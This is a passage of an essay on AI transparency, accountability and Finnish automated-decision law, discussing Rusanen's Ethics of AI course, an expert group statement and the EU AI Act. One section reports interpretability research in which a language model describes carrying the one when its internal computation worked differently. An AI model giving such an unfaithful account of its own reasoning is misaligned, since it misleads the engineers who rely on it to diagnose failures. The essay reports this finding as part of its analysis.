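The course's claim is too broad, though, because people can detect many faults from outside. In what Aula and Erkkilä call algorithmic audits, investigators systematically analyse a system's outcomes for bias, often without access to the system itself. An auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the answers, which can show that a model treats two districts differently. The auditor will usually have to look inside the system to find out whether the cause is the training data, a programming error or a deliberate choice.

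An ordinary statement of reasons can help too. If the refusal letter gives the income on record, the applicant can compare €1,300 with a payslip and see that something is wrong. "€100 less" does not by itself reveal the error. In their ministry slides, Rusanen and Ouli point out that Finnish administrative law already required authorities to state which facts and evidence had affected a decision and which provisions they had applied. They classify this duty under explainability. Under traceability, they list the duties to keep a register of what the authority did at each stage of a case and to be able to demonstrate compliance with data protection law. Anyone investigating a faulty decision afterwards would need such records.

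### Accountability

Finding the double entry doesn't help the applicant unless some official has to correct it. Aula and Erkkilä argue more generally that people call for AI transparency because they want accountability, but transparency does not automatically lead to it. Knowing about a harm may be useless if no law forbids it. Most citizens lack the knowledge or resources to challenge an algorithmic decision, and selective disclosure can give them a false sense of security. A company can also hide important information by releasing so much data that nobody can find it.

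They also see transparency as a political concept that companies, developers and citizens compete over. The course, by contrast, calls it "ethically neutral" and says that its relevance depends on the question at hand. A fact about a system's workings is neither good nor bad, but somebody has to decide which facts to disclose and to whom, and that decision favours some people over others. An agency might, for example, publish its source code but withhold its error rates, which are more likely to embarrass it.

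Disclosing more to the public is not always better either. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, examines objections to such disclosure, including the loss of privacy when datasets become public and the risk that people will game an algorithm once they know how it works. The Ethics of AI MOOC's *Transparency and the risks of openness* likewise warns that too much openness in the wrong context can do harm. It calls for balancing openness with security but does not say how.

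Giving regulators more access than the public gets would avoid much of this difficulty. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on three EU laws, finds that the individual rights in these laws remain relevant but cannot secure trustworthy AI on their own. Oversight bodies have much greater access to information about AI systems, and she considers their effectiveness crucial. This would depend on their resources, commitment and independence from political and industry pressure. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, feared that searching for a "right to an explanation" in data protection law would encourage a "transparency fallacy". They saw more promise in other parts of the law, such as impact assessments and certification.

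Rusanen's question of whom a system is transparent *to* helps here, and the slides name officials and legislators. But they focus mostly on whether a person can understand a system, and less on what that person then has the power to do, which is what worries Aula, Erkkilä and Söderlund.

### How much can literacy do?

The course suggests that better algorithmic literacy may be the best practical way to open up black boxes for ordinary users. It is right to be tentative, because literacy addresses only one kind of opacity. Jenna Burrell, whose work is used by Aula and Erkkilä as well as by Larsson and colleagues, distinguished three sources: organisations keep secrets, people lack technical skills, and machine-learning models are hard to interpret in themselves. Literacy helps with the second. However skilled the applicant with the double entry was, they could not find the fault without seeing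 the record.

Larsson and colleagues also worry that literacy, as a policy, can shift scrutiny from companies and authorities to individual users, who must then educate themselves, keep up with the technology and take action. Online privacy notices show how this can go wrong. They supply plenty of information, but several studies have found that most consumers don't understand it. Many users feel overwhelmed and ignore it.

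Teaching people about AI is still useful, because a person who knows that software can work from a wrong record is more likely to ask to see that record. But literacy probably does the most good when the person also has access and authority. Rusanen's slides lend this some support, since they describe the literacy required as varying with the role. A caseworker who can overrule the system needs to know more about it than an applicant does, and it is reasonable to expect the caseworker's employer to pay for the training.

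### Can anyone make deep learning transparent?

The course says that many of the most efficient deep-learning models are black boxes "almost by definition", and that researchers seem to think full transparency is highly unlikely. This was a common view at the time. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes machine-learned functions with millions of interdependent internal values, and acknowledges that people may never completely understand how these functions produce decisions.

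Researchers can now see much more of how a model works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach an answer. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network and used it to identify which internal features influenced others. They then altered those features in the original model to check whether the output changed as predicted. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

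That explanation is easy to understand but wrong about what happened inside the model, which is why the course's two senses of transparency have to be kept separate. Hearing about carrying the one will satisfy a user but mislead an engineer who is investigating a failure. Methods for looking inside a model also still work only some of the time. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that theirs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

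This evidence therefore does not remove the doubt about *full* transparency, but "almost by definition" looks too strong. How opaque a network is depends partly on the tools available, as Humphreys's reference to a given time suggests. Rydenfelt and colleagues take a similar middle position. They see no guarantee that explainable AI, which typically describes a complicated model using a simpler one, will solve the problem for every result. But they also think the problem is easy to exaggerate, since communities build up scientific understanding together, and it does not depend on what one researcher can hold in mind.

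Another option is not to use a black box. Larsson and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that, when the stakes are high, developers should always try to use models that people can interpret from the start. The €1,200 rule is simple enough to write on one line, so an agency doesn't need a neural network to apply it.

### What the law now requires

Finnish law on decisions by public authorities comes close to Rudin's position. When Rusanen made her slides, Finland had no general law on automated decision-making. In the memorandum *Arviomuistio hallinnon automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvistä yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeista* (Vainio, Tarkka and Jaatinen, 2020), the Ministry of Justice examined whether the country needed one. Parliament then added chapter 8b on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act, and the chapter has applied since 1 May 2023. An authority may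 automate a decision only if the case needs no individual discretion, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules people wrote in advance, so a model that has learned its own rules from data may not make the decision. The authority must tell the person that it decided the case automatically. Unless the authority has granted the whole claim, the person must also be able to request a free review.

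EU data protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that providing a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. This supports what the course says about both code and counterfactual explanations. The woman was also entitled to know which of her personal data had gone into the assessment, and this information would expose a double entry.

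The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, explains that Article 49 requires high-risk systems to be registered in a public database, and that Article 50 requires disclosure when people are dealing with an AI system or with certain artificial content. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. Under the Act as adopted, all three articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those used in public benefits.

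The Act would probably not cover the invented benefit system. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Finnish authorities may automate decisions only with such rules. An applicant in Finland would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act and data protection law to get the double entry corrected.

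## What has Rusanen told students, officials and the public about AI ethics?

Rusanen has told students, officials and the public that AI ethics is mainly about what people use the technology for, so better software alone will not settle it. She coordinated a free online course, served as secretary of an expert group that commented on planned legislation, and gave interviews about why everyone should know something about the subject. She also said that technology itself can be neutral, which does not fit well with some of her other advice.

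### The Ethics of AI course

In a March 2022 FCAI interview, *Understanding the ethics of AI is a necessary civic skill*, Rusanen recalls that students suddenly began flocking to her elective course on the philosophy of AI. Officials were asking the same questions as the students, and she had no up-to-date material on AI's effects on society to give them. In late winter 2019 Teemu Roos and Patrik Floréen of FCAI suggested an online course on AI ethics. Rusanen took the lead because she had made online teaching material before.

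The university opened the English version of the course on 27 November 2020, according to FCAI's *The Ethics of AI online course urges us to consider what technology* (2020). It planned Finnish and Swedish versions for early 2021 but did not open them until 23 November that year. Its partners were the Ministry of Finance and the cities of Helsinki, Amsterdam and London. The course is worth two credits and requires no coding skills, though it helps to know the basics of machine learning. It has no videos, so people can take it on a phone with a slow connection.

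Class Central's *Ethics of AI*, an entry in a catalogue of online courses, lists the question that each chapter asks:

| Chapter | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | What is AI ethics? |
| 2. Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | What should we do? |
| 3. Accountability | Who should be blamed? |
| 4. Transparency | Should we know how AI works? |
| 5. Human rights | Should AI respect and promote rights? |
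| 6. Fairness | Should AI be fair and non-discriminative? |
| 7. AI ethics in practice | How might AI ethics develop? |

Most of these headings could come from the ethics guidelines that companies and governments publish. At the launch, Rusanen said organisations often did a half-baked job of putting such guidelines into practice, and mentioned "ethics washing", which means polishing one's public image on false grounds. She also criticised the belief that simple principles and more technology can resolve ethical problems that are "rooted deep within society". The course therefore asks students to apply the principles to real cases from the partners.

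In the City of Helsinki's case, an algorithm would search residents' health data for people with a raised risk of, say, cardiovascular disease, and the city would invite them for check-ups. Pasi Rautio, a project manager for the city, said that this could improve lives and cut costs, but asked whether it would be ethical. Preventing harm is a reason to offer the check-ups. However, residents gave their data in order to get treatment, and some may not want the city to assess their risk. The algorithm would also have the least data on people who rarely see a doctor, which seems unfair to them. A more accurate algorithm would find more of the people at risk, but residents could still object that they had not consented, so the case supports Rusanen's point.

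The University of Helsinki names Rusanen and Jukka K. Nurminen, a professor of computer science, as the responsible teachers. The other main contributors were Santeri Räisänen, Sasu Tarkoma and the illustrator Saara Halmetoja. The credits do not list who wrote each chapter.

The course had more than 2,000 active students in 2021, and by March 2022 more than 60,000 people had browsed the material. Rusanen received enquiries from South and Central America and from several UN organisations. These figures show wide interest but don't measure how many people finished the course or what they learned. The course's home page, the University of Helsinki's *Ethics of AI*, mentions no revision. A revision would be useful because parts of the text are out of date, such as the transparency chapter's remark about deep learning. The licence lets other teachers adapt the material for non-commercial use,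 provided they credit the creators and use the same licence.

### The Ministry of Finance's expert group

The Ministry of Finance (Valtiovarainministeriö) set up the group in 2020 to discuss current questions about AI and digitalisation and to take positions on proposals such as new regulation. The group's clearest documented contribution is *Tekoäly ja digitalisaation tutkimuksen asiantuntijaryhmän lausunto* (Valtiovarainministeriö, 2020), a statement that Rusanen signed as secretary on 11 September 2020. It responds to the Ministry of Justice's memorandum on automated decisions and gives the group's shared position, so its arguments are not necessarily Rusanen's own.

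The group called the memorandum a good starting point, but wanted it to exclude more clearly, for now, systems that only assist officials, typically by drafting a decision that an official then completes. The group thought regulating such systems raised too many open questions, which called for closer study of the technology, how officials really use it and developments in Europe.

The group also admitted that the line between assisting and deciding is hard to draw. It gave the example of a trial in which authorities flagged warning signs about children in several registers. When a child's score passed a threshold, the system notified officials, who could then investigate whether the child needed protection. The group asked whether the system's recommendation has in effect become the decision if officials open an investigation only because of the system's summary.

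*Finland* (Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi, 2020) describes a similar project in South Karelia. Its model combined data from maternity clinics, schools, health care and social services, and identified 1,340 risk factors, from a child's bad teeth to parents' missed appointments. The developers wanted automatic alarms about individual children, but existing law did not allow them.

Such cases make it risky to leave assistive systems out. In its own reply to the memorandum, Finland's National Courts Administration objected that even mild automation influences what an official notices and which options the official considers. The Ministry of Finance also disagreed with the group it had appointed, calling the proposed scope too narrow. It did not think lawmakers could separate automated processes from the surrounding services and information systems at that stage. The group's advice makes sense if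 a second law follows soon after the first. Otherwise, people whose cases a system has strongly influenced lack the protection that the law gives people whose cases a system has decided.

The memorandum had objected that a machine-learning system produces only a prediction based on probabilities, not a legal assessment. The group replied that legal assessments often rest on probabilities too, for example when someone estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, and that machine-learning predictions are often better than those made by other methods. It thought the real problem was opacity. Officials may not know whether the factors behind a prediction matter in law, and the person concerned may not know what would have changed the decision.

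That seems right about probability, but opacity is not the only problem. The legal scholar Markku Suksi argued in his reply that a learning system bases its decisions on earlier decisions, and so only indirectly on the law. Suppose officials had wrongly refused a certain kind of claim for years. A model trained on their decisions would learn to refuse it too, even if anyone could see exactly how the model worked.

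The group also found difficulties in ordinary rule-based software. To automate a decision, programmers have to turn legal norms into yes/no rules, which is not trivial and can introduce bias. Some systems give points for various factors and grant support to applicants who reach a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 10 points, and an applicant gets 6 for a low income, 5 for a serious illness and 4 for having small children. A parent with a low income gets 6 + 4 = 10 and receives support, but a seriously ill parent with a higher income gets 5 + 4 = 9 and does not. If illness were worth 6 points, both would qualify. When a law grants support to people "in need" without specifying how many points an illness is worth, whoever sets the number is interpreting the law.

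Vainio and colleagues included the points about assistive systems and scoring in the Ministry of Justice's summary of the 65 replies, published in February 2021. The officials preparing the law therefore took note of them, but that doesn't show that the group influenced the outcome. The law deals with automated decisions, as the group wanted, but the memorandum had already taken that direction, and the Legal Register Centre had also asked for preparatory systems to be left out. According to *Hyvää hallintoa algoritmeilla* (2025), a master's thesis on central government, the software behind these decisions did not yet use AI.

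### What Rusanen told the public

In the April 2021 interview with FCAI, Rusanen said that everyone should develop AI literacy, because we are all already part of AI systems. Algorithms help to calculate taxes and benefits, choose what people see on social media and suggest partners on dating apps. Shopping centres use image recognition to count visitors. She said that many people accepted this for tracking the coronavirus, but asked at what point counting becomes surveillance.

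In March 2022 Rusanen said that citizens need to know at least enough about how algorithms are used to judge whether things are moving in a good or a bad direction. That knowledge would help someone vote or take part in a public debate, but it would not be enough to challenge a faulty benefit decision. Her aim fits what she wrote in a book published in autumn 2021. The University of Helsinki quotes her as writing there that AI ethics has become "a question about politics, money and power", and that this makes it more important to discuss the goals of AI development.

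One of those political questions concerns what Rusanen called the "default citizen", the person around whom AI-based public services are organised. She gave no example, but the Ministry of Finance's AuroraAI programme provides one. According to Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi, its planners wanted to automatically identify "life events", such as moving to a new city to study, losing a job or retiring, and recommend matching services. This suits people whose lives resemble the cases the planners had in mind. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi point out that many people would frown on a system that offered divorce services as soon as a couple met the statistical criteria. They also ask whether such a system should maximise the use of services, minimise costs or improve well-being.

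Designing services for a default citizen can also leave out whole groups. Suksi noted that Finnish authorities had not always considered language rights when they automated their work. A service designed as if everyone reads Finnish will fail some Swedish speakers, although Swedish is also a national language.

Rusanen wanted developers to deal with such questions from the start by considering whom a product affects, how to protect those people's rights and what the consequences for them might be. She said that they must do this "at each design meeting", and that having an ethics adviser approve the finished product is not enough. This is sound advice, since a change that takes an hour at the first meeting may require rebuilding the system a year later. But raising these questions at meetings helps only if someone present can change the plan, and developers may not have the final say over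 what their company sells or to whom.

She was most critical of companies. She said that some Finnish companies would do well to improve, and that many companies promote moral regulation within the EU but have no qualms about selling products to China for mass surveillance. She called this hypocrisy but named no firms. A company could consistently reply that it obeys the law wherever it sells and supports EU rules because they bind its competitors too. But it cannot give this reply if it defends the rules on moral grounds, because people in China have the same interest in not being watched.

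Rusanen expected the EU's forthcoming rules to emphasise human rights, and suggested that they might treat facial recognition as an application with a high risk of abuse. Both interviews appeared before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and neither discusses large language models or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. Two other members of the expert group, Tarkoma and Laitinen (2021), wrote in *Filosofia kohtasi teknologian* ("Philosophy met technology") that the fear of an AI becoming more intelligent than humans and turning against them resembled science fiction. They considered the misuse of AI in weapons, surveillance and the oppression of minorities already more or less a reality. Rusanen introduced the set of articles that included their essay, but did not comment on this judgement.

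### Can technology be neutral?

Rusanen said in the 2021 interview that technology itself "can be neutral, good in one application and less good in another". Unlocking a phone with a thumbprint is handy, but fingerprint recognition might be unacceptable elsewhere. She said ethical problems usually come from the applications and the social context.

Blomqvist, Ruckenstein and Saranto (2021), who all belonged to the expert group, take a similar view in *Luottamus dataan ja algoritmeihin syntyy ihmisen ja teknologian vuorovaikutuksesta* ("Trust in data and algorithms arises from the interaction of people and technology"). They call the term "ethical AI" misleading because AI does not promote desirable practices by itself. One of their examples is workplace technology that measures employees' sleep or exercise. It can improve well-being, but it could also be oppressive because employers have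 power over employees. They therefore think that employees should help to introduce it and keep the right to decide whether to share their data.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg disagreed in a much-quoted 1986 remark, which gives artists.fi's *Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral* its title. One reason to agree with him is that designers make value judgements before anyone uses the product. In the invented points system, someone decided that a serious illness counts for less than a low income. In South Karelia, somebody had to decide that the project should predict low average grades as well as substance abuse and being taken into custody. Finland's Ombudsman for Equality warned in a reply to the Ministry of Justice that a seemingly neutral criterion can in practice separate people by sex, age or origin. A system with such a criterion would treat some people unfairly even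 if an official applied it exactly as intended.

Rusanen could answer that a points system for benefits is already an application, and that she was talking about the technology behind it. Adding up points does not in itself make a system fair or unfair. But this answer applies only to general techniques, and people mostly deal with finished products. Even a general technique can favour some people over others. Machine learning, for example, often works better with more data, which favours organisations that already have a lot. Tarkoma and Laitinen also think that whether technology turns out well depends decisively on politics and social structures, but they add that technology may change those structures. They worry that a few global companies now control most data.

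This weaker claim about general techniques is compatible with Rusanen's demand for ethics at every design meeting. Developers at these meetings decide what a technique will be used for and whom it will affect, and those decisions raise ethical questions even if the technique itself is neutral. The claim is also compatible with her criticism of companies that sell to China, since a seller who knows that a buyer wants a camera system for mass surveillance cannot excuse the sale by saying that cameras are neutral.

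Her further remark that ethical problems usually do not come from "the functions of the specific applications themselves" is hard to reconcile with the points system, where the function itself is wrong. Using the system more carefully would not help the seriously ill parent who scored 9. Someone would have to change the points, preferably while designing the system. Rusanen's later comments come closer to this view. In 2022 she told FCAI that algorithms do not suddenly give a society new values, but "reshape the ways in which societal structures are built".
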